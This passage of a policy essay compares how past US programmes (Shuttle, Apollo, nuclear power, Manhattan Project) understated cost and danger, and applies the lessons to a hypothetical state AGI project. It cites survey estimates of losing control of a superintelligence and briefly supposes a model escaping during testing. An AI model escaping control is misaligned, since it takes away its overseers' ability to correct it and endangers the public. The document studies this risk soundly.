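| Alignment researchers the Harrises spoke to | Losing control of a superintelligence after building it | Typically 10–80% |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | AI killing everyone within a decade | More than 10% |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction | At least 10%, according to 38–51% of them, depending on the wording |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causing human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
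| Experienced forecasters, 2022 | AI causing human extinction by 2100 | 0.4% (median) |

Some of the disagreement isn't real, because these are different questions. Losing control of a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, and people may not build one this century. The answers also depend on who was asked. The Harrises based their range on conversations with 12 current or former lab researchers, who may have been more worried than their colleagues. The Harrises noticed no difference between researchers with and without a financial stake in a lab, which is weak evidence against the theory that the worry is a sales tactic.

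Much of the disagreement is real, though. Researchers have no past cases to count, so they have to rely partly on experiments with today's models, and they dispute whether the results apply to much more capable ones. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anything "from very easy to impossible".

The probability of losing control also depends on how the project is run. A team that tests each model for six months and can stop if it finds a problem is much less likely to lose control than a team with a fixed deadline. The commission didn't say which kind of project it wanted, so no one could have told Congress how dangerous the project would be.

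Advocates can therefore defend a wide range of risk estimates. The Harrises' range for the single question of loss of control spans a factor of eight, while the high total in the project's worked budget was about three times the low one. This supports the shading model's assumption that advocates have more room to shade risk than cost.

That range is wide enough to change the decision. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If both outcomes are equally bad, the United States should go ahead. If the chance of losing control is 30%, well within the Harrises' range, it shouldn't. An advocate of the project could tell Congress 10%, cite a respected researcher who agrees, and never have to mention that others estimate 30%.

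## Whether past state programmes understated cost or danger more

The shading model predicts that advocates will understate danger more than cost. Flyvbjerg's transport data can't test this because they cover only money, but four American programmes left enough of a record to compare errors about cost with errors about danger: the Space Shuttle, Apollo, civilian nuclear power and the Manhattan Project.

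### What the Space Shuttle was supposed to cost

In the early 1970s NASA had to persuade Congress and a sceptical budget office to pay for a reusable spacecraft, the space shuttle. The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. said in Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011) that NASA talked about 48 flights a year, at a marginal cost of about $15 million each. The shuttle flew about four times a year. Pielke (2011) put the average cost of a flight at about $1.2 billion during the operating years, or $1.5 billion over the programme's whole life, in 2010 dollars.

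Consumer prices rose about 5.6-fold between 1970 and 2010, so $15 million in 1970 equals $84 million in 2010 dollars. *The Space Shuttle Decision Revisited* (2011), which defends the original analysis and is quoted on a blog, gives the promised range as $15 million to $30 million per flight, depending on how often the Shuttle flew. The top of that range equals about $169 million in 2010 dollars, so each flight cost between 7 and 14 times what NASA had promised.

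As with Golden Dome, the comparison depends largely on what one counts. The $15 million was the extra cost of one more flight, whereas the $1.2 billion also covers launch sites and a permanent workforce. GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993) reports that NASA put the average cost of a flight in 1993 at $413.5 million, excluding $30.2 billion of past development, and the cost of one more flight at $44.4 million. The original $15 million was equivalent to about $56 million in 1993 prices. On the narrowest measure, then, the Shuttle cost less than promised, and a NASA official could truthfully have told Congress so.

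NASA underestimated the Shuttle's cost per flight mostly because it overestimated how often the Shuttle would fly. GAO's *Space Shuttle* puts operating costs at about $2.6 billion in 1994, when the Shuttle flew about eight times a year, or $325 million per flight. If NASA had flown 40 more flights that year at $44.4 million each, the average would have dropped to $91 million. That would still have been 60% more than NASA originally promised, which was about $57 million in 1994 dollars, but the actual average was nearly six times the promised cost.

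Congress was warned about this early. Senator Walter Mondale asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to check NASA's claim that the Shuttle would save $5.2 billion compared with existing rockets. *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) found that the claim depended mainly on how many flights NASA assumed. NASA had also left out a cheaper family of new rockets that its own contractor had studied. Compared with those, the Shuttle would save only $2.6 billion. While GAO was finishing its report, NASA raised its forecast from 581 flights to 779 and its claimed saving to $16 billion.

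Some of the smaller mistakes look honest. NASA forgot the hydraulic system ($58 million) and the cost of running a second launch site ($100 million), but it also forgot about $200 million of bulk discounts that would have made the Shuttle look cheaper. It later corrected its figures upward, raising the projected cost of a flight by 73% after inflation between 1976 and 1980, before the Shuttle had flown.

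### What NASA said about losing one

When deciding how many Shuttle orbiters to buy, NASA assumed that it would lose no more than one in the first 1,000 flights. GAO thought this might be optimistic. It estimated how many orbiters NASA would lose in 581 flights at the loss rates of other aircraft, though it warned that none was closely comparable. The estimate was one or two at the rate of either commercial airlines or the X-15 rocket plane, and about twelve at the rate of the F-111 bomber. NASA lost two orbiters in 135 flights, or one in 68, about 15 times the assumed rate.

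*The Space Shuttle Decision Revisited* disagrees with the GAO audit about what NASA had disclosed, and says that reports and testimony to Congress clearly stated a 2% launch risk. If so, Congress heard a figure slightly higher than the real risk. The audit is better evidence of NASA's position, because the auditors were writing at the time and NASA had commented on their findings. But both accounts could be right if the 2% included failed launches from which the orbiter would return.

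By the mid-1980s NASA's managers gave a far lower figure. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

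The engineers had evidence from a range safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a mature design might lower the failure rate to 1 in 50, and special care might get it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

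Some engineers were more optimistic. Those at Rocketdyne, which made the main engines, estimated the chance of failure for the engines alone at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, more than thirty times as high, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100.

The 24 safe flights before Challenger couldn't settle the argument over the shuttle's risk. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, NASA had a 79% chance of completing all 24 without a loss. Managers still took each success as reassurance. When hot gas eroded a rubber seal in a booster by a third of the depth that would have made it fail, they called this a safety factor of three, although the seal wasn't supposed to erode at all.

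Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of success "in order to ensure the supply of funds", or that they may have believed it. The best evidence of deliberate understatement concerns a plutonium-powered probe that the Shuttle was due to launch. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, recounts that a safety study found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, and that NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. According to an Air Force review, the study had disregarded its own data, "apparently per sponsor direction".

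The sociologist Diane Vaughan judged the launch itself less harshly. According to Jones, she expected to find misconduct but concluded that managers had followed NASA's rules and sincerely accepted the risk, having got used to damaged seals. A National Academies text on NASA's risk management distinguishes "psychological" confidence, which comes from believing oneself competent, from "engineering" confidence, which comes from understanding the system in depth. NASA's managers had plenty of psychological confidence. Vaughan's account fits them better than a plan to deceive does, but it doesn't explain the plutonium study.

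Saving money also made the Shuttle more dangerous. In 1971 the budget office insisted on a low ceiling for NASA's spending, and NASA offered to hold the Shuttle to a billion dollars a year. The National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* explains that this was enough to build an orbiter but not a booster as well. NASA eventually chose solid-fuel boosters, which were cheaper to develop, and the failure of a booster joint destroyed Challenger. *The Space Shuttle Decision Revisited* claims that liquid-fuel boosters would have roughly halved both running costs and risks.

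The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed the second shuttle loss, in 2003, to the programme's history and its management at the time. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reports that the board included the compromises NASA had made to win approval for the shuttle among the causes.

### Apollo, where the advocate raised the price

NASA's staff at first greatly underestimated the cost of landing on the Moon. According to The Strategist, they estimated about $7 billion in 1961, managers padded this to between $10 billion and $12 billion, and within hours James Webb, who ran the agency, raised it to $20 billion. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, drawing on a biography of Webb, gives the figures as $10 billion, $13 billion and more than $20 billion. In that account, Webb complained that his staff were assuming "everything's going to work every time",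 and later called his increase "an administrator's discount".

Lafleur's *Costs of US piloted programs* gives Apollo's final cost as about $20 billion in the dollars of the time. NASA gave Congress a fuller total of $25.4 billion in 1973. Webb's estimate was therefore either right or about a fifth too low. The staff's estimate of $7 billion would have led to an overrun of around 200%.

The shading model doesn't allow for this, because its advocate knows the true cost. Webb didn't, and a large margin protected him from having to ask Congress for more money later. But a higher estimate also made the programme harder to approve. *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* reports that two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Webb told President Kennedy that a landing would cost more than $20 billion, and Kennedy put off the decision. He changed his mind within weeks, after the failed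 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had added to the pressure for a success.

Webb could be candid about cost once Kennedy wanted the programme badly enough. Jones likewise argues that Apollo had strong support in Congress and didn't need exaggerated claims, while the unpopular Shuttle did. But Webb didn't trust that support to last. According to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, he tried to commit presidents and Congress to long-term funding, without much success. His contractors had less reason to be cautious about price. North American Aviation won the contract for the main spacecraft in November 1961, and by the following spring its estimate had increased substantially, according to NASA.

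NASA was less candid about danger, even with all that support. Engineers often repeat a story that a contractor calculated that Apollo had less than a 5% chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely, and that NASA's administrator stopped the work because "the numbers could do irreparable harm". Jones tells the story second-hand and attributes the analysis to NASA itself. Other versions credit General Electric, which certainly had people who could have done it. *Reliability Engineering at GE Apollo Support Department* describes Miller's work there on what might delay a Moon launch. None of this confirms the 5% figure or the administrator's words.

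The broader claim has stronger support. Jones (2018), in *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, likewise concludes that NASA gave up mathematical risk analysis because the results were unacceptably pessimistic. Bell and Esch (1989), in *The Space Shuttle*, say that NASA relied on careful design instead of calculating probabilities until the Challenger accident.

If the 5% figure is genuine, it was far too low for the spacecraft that flew. NASA attempted seven landings and achieved six, and the crew of the failed attempt, Apollo 13, got home. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the odds of six or more successes would have been about one in ten million. Three astronauts did die in a fire on the ground in 1967. An agency can therefore suppress a risk estimate that overstates the danger, but it can't know at the time that the estimate is too pessimistic. Jones blames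 the Shuttle disasters on the decision, because NASA went on to design the Shuttle without learning how dangerous it was. That probably gives one decision too much weight, since the Shuttle's designers also had to work within the billion-dollar limit.

### The reactor study that stayed in a drawer

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1957 it published a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory of the worst accident that a large reactor might have. The study's upper estimate was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. That year Congress capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million.

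The cap was due to expire in 1967, so in 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven to update the study. Supporters hoped that a decade of better engineering would lower its estimates. But companies were now planning reactors several times as large, containing much more radioactive material. The researchers' working papers described an accident that could kill as many as 45,000 people and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania.

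The AEC never published the update. In 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the congressional committee that oversaw it. He said that serious accidents had become less likely, but acknowledged that the consequences of the worst ones could be substantially greater than the 1957 study had suggested. He didn't give the number of deaths. Congress extended the liability cap that year. The working papers came out only in 1973, after critics demanded them.

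Seaborg's letter was accurate. Officials also had a reasonable objection to the figure of 45,000, which assumed that nearly every safeguard would fail and came with no reliable estimate of how likely that was. But the AEC had published the same kind of figure in 1957, also without a reliable probability, and became reluctant to publish when the number rose thirteenfold. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its two jobs to separate agencies.

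The industry's cost estimates were wrong too, and far more visibly. The Energy Department later found that 75 American plants begun between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times, after inflation, what the power companies, not the AEC, had first estimated. Customers and shareholders saw the bills, and orders for new plants stopped. No American reactor has had an accident close to Brookhaven's worst case, so nobody can say whether the estimate of 3,400 deaths or 45,000 was more accurate.

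### The Manhattan Project

In June 1942 President Roosevelt approved plans for the atomic bomb that called for about $90 million in the first year. That December Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office, sent him a fuller report itemising about $500 million. By the end of 1945 the project had spent about $1.9 billion, nearly four times Bush's figure. Few members of Congress who voted for the money knew what it was for, so it's hard to argue that Bush set the figure low to win their votes. Nobody had built plants to make bomb material before, and the Army pursued several methods at once because it didn't know which would work.

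The scientists took one danger very seriously. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. A bomb would be hot enough to make some nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nitrogen fuse, the reaction would spread around the world.

For the reaction to spread, the burning air would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it radiated energy away. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon found reasons to think it couldn't. Teller and two colleagues later analysed the problem in more detail, deliberately assuming that nitrogen fused more readily than anyone expected. Even then, the air lost more energy than it gained at every temperature they considered. Their 1946 report still recommended further work because the argument was complicated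 and there was little experimental evidence.

The Manhattan Project's physicists correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, even though they worked in secret, with no outside regulator and under pressure to win a war. It helped that they could use physics to calculate an upper limit. They also had a personal interest in the answer, since igniting the atmosphere would have killed them and their families.

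Fallout mainly endangered people outside the programme. Two scientists at Los Alamos warned in the spring of 1945 that the first test, Trinity, could spread radioactive dust over parts of New Mexico. The Army sent out monitors and had trucks ready for an evacuation, but it didn't warn residents, because that would have revealed the secret. After the test on 16 July, monitors found high readings in inhabited areas about 20 miles away. The Army evacuated nobody and told newspapers that an ammunition dump had exploded.

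Five days after the Trinity test, the Manhattan Project's chief doctor, Stafford Warren, advised that any future test site should have no people within 150 miles. In 1951 the government began testing bombs in Nevada, about 65 miles from Las Vegas. The National Cancer Institute concluded in 2020, with great uncertainty, that Trinity's fallout had probably caused or would cause several hundred cancers. In 2025 Congress first offered compensation to New Mexicans who had lived downwind of the test.

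The Manhattan Project's longest-lasting cost came from Hanford, in Washington state, where it made its plutonium. The site cost about $390 million during the war, or roughly $7 billion in 2025 dollars. In 2025 the Energy Department estimated that the remaining clean-up would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion, at least 50 times as much. Most of that is due to work done after the project ended, when the government added six reactors to the original three and made plutonium there until 1987. But the wartime engineers stored waste in single-walled steel tanks as a temporary measure and left a permanent solution for later, without estimating its cost.

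### The errors side by side

In this table, a ratio above 1 means that the stated figure was too low.

| | Stated figure | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | | | |
| Shuttle, per flight in 2010 dollars | $84–169 million | $1.2 billion | 7–14 |
| Apollo, total | $20 billion | $20–25 billion | 1.0–1.3 |
| Nuclear plants begun in 1966–77 | Power companies' first estimates | Three times as much | 3 |
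| Manhattan Project, total | $500 million | $1.9 billion | 4 |
| Hanford clean-up | None | $364–589 billion still to spend | No comparable number |
| **Danger** | | | |
| Losing a Shuttle, NASA's 1972 assumption | At most 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 135 | 15 |
| Losing a Shuttle, managers in the mid-1980s | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 135 | 1,500 |
| Losing a Shuttle, engineers in the mid-1980s | About 1 in 100 | 2 in 135 | 1.5 |
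| Apollo failing to land and return a crew | More than 95%, if the story is true | 1 in 7 | 0.15 |
| Deaths in the worst reactor accident | 3,400 published, 45,000 withheld | No such accident | No comparable number |
| Cancers from Trinity's fallout | None | Several hundred, by a later estimate | No comparable number |
| Igniting the atmosphere | Not expected at any temperature | Didn't happen | No comparable number |

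The factor of 1,500 for danger comes from an estimate NASA's managers gave more than a decade after President Nixon approved the Shuttle, so it does not show that governments understate danger a hundred times as much as cost. At approval, NASA understated the cost by a factor of 7 to 14 and the danger by a factor of about 15. Those are close enough to call equal, especially as the danger factor is based on only two accidents. With so few, the true risk could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, which would put the danger factor anywhere from 2 to more than 50.

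Two accidents are still enough to rule out the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that risk, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million. Even at 1 in 1,000, it would have been a little under 1%.

Comparing the errors as ratios also makes the case that programmes understated danger more than cost look stronger than it is, because a small probability can believably be understated by a much larger factor than a budget can. An official who wanted to understate the cost of a $10 billion project a thousandfold would have to claim that it will cost $10 million, which no one would believe. Understating a 1 in 100 risk of disaster as 1 in 100,000 changes the stated chance of a safe flight only from 99% to 99.999%, which seems like a small difference.

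Converting both Shuttle errors into money reverses the result, making the error in cost the larger one. In the early 1970s, NASA expected an orbiter to cost about $250 million. Losing one every 68 flights instead of every 1,000 adds about $3.5 million to the cost of each flight, and valuing the lives of seven astronauts at $100 million each adds about $10 million more. The error in operating cost was nearly $200 million a flight in the same dollars. These figures leave out the cost of grounding the Shuttle for two years or more after each accident, but including it would still leave the error in operating cost larger.

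Advocates of an AGI project could easily understate its danger by more than its cost, because the possible losses are so much larger. Suppose an accident would do $10 trillion of damage, about a third of a year's American output, and an advocate puts its chance at 1% when the evidence supports 10%. The advocate has understated the expected damage by $900 billion, which is more than the low version of the project's five-year budget.

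The cases are also few, and they are well known for reasons that could skew the comparison. Feynman's contrast made the Shuttle the standard example of officials understating risk, so it would be expected to support that conclusion. People would write much less about a programme whose managers estimated its dangers correctly and which had no accidents. Apollo is famous because it worked, and Webb might look less wise if a booster had exploded in 1968.

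The gaps in the table are probably better evidence than the ratios. Each programme, even the secret one, had a cost estimate that somebody could later compare with actual spending. Only NASA estimated a probability of failure, and if the Apollo story is true, it kept that estimate to itself. The AEC withheld a number, and the Army told residents near Trinity nothing. Like the US-China commission, these officials mostly gave the public no risk estimate, rather than an understated one.

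### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over at least fifty other analogies for AI, and accepts that it captures well how much one person can decide. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier lab can decide more or less alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But Gibbons notes that a missile kills people within half an hour, whereas a released model does its damage later, when some of its users misuse it.

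In this respect, AI may be more like Trinity's fallout than a missile. If a state project released a model that made fraud and hacking somewhat easier everywhere, investigators might argue for years about how much damage it had caused, and the official who had called it safe would probably have retired before they agreed. A model that escaped during testing would be more like Challenger, because the accident would have a clear date and cause, and a commission would investigate it. Officials therefore have more reason to be careful about an escape than about a release whose harm is hard to measure.

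The scientists who studied the atmosphere could calculate a limit, and the engineers who doubted the Shuttle could draw on the record of nearly 2,900 rocket flights. Nobody building AGI has a comparable calculation or record, so the technical reassurance in the nuclear record is a poor guide. The institutional lessons apply better because they don't depend on physics. A government that both ran an AGI project and judged its safety would have the AEC's conflict of interest. Under a deadline, it would also have the Shuttle managers' reasons for treating each test without a disaster as proof of safety.

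An AGI project could also copy some better habits from the Cold War. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that American nuclear researchers devised the first formal frameworks for weighing the risks of powerful technologies while the United States was racing the Soviet Union. It argues that people now cite a supposed race with China as a reason to abandon those frameworks for AI. If that history is right, being in a race is a weak reason for an AGI project not to estimate its risks.

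The historian Adam Tooze objects to the whole comparison. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people turn to such analogies when they are uncertain because the stories end reassuringly: the nuclear arms race was managed, and the West won the Cold War. In a Caixin column, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's 'Manhattan Project'", 2026), he adds that AI came out of private companies, from the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. Unlike the Army's bomb programme, a state AGI project would start with companies that have share prices to protect.

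Tooze's point about endings also applies to cost. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both achieved their goals, so naming a new programme after either one leaves out the chance of spending all the money without achieving the goal. The American government also tried to build a nuclear-powered bomber, starting in 1946. It had spent about $1 billion when Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, and no aircraft had ever flown on nuclear power.
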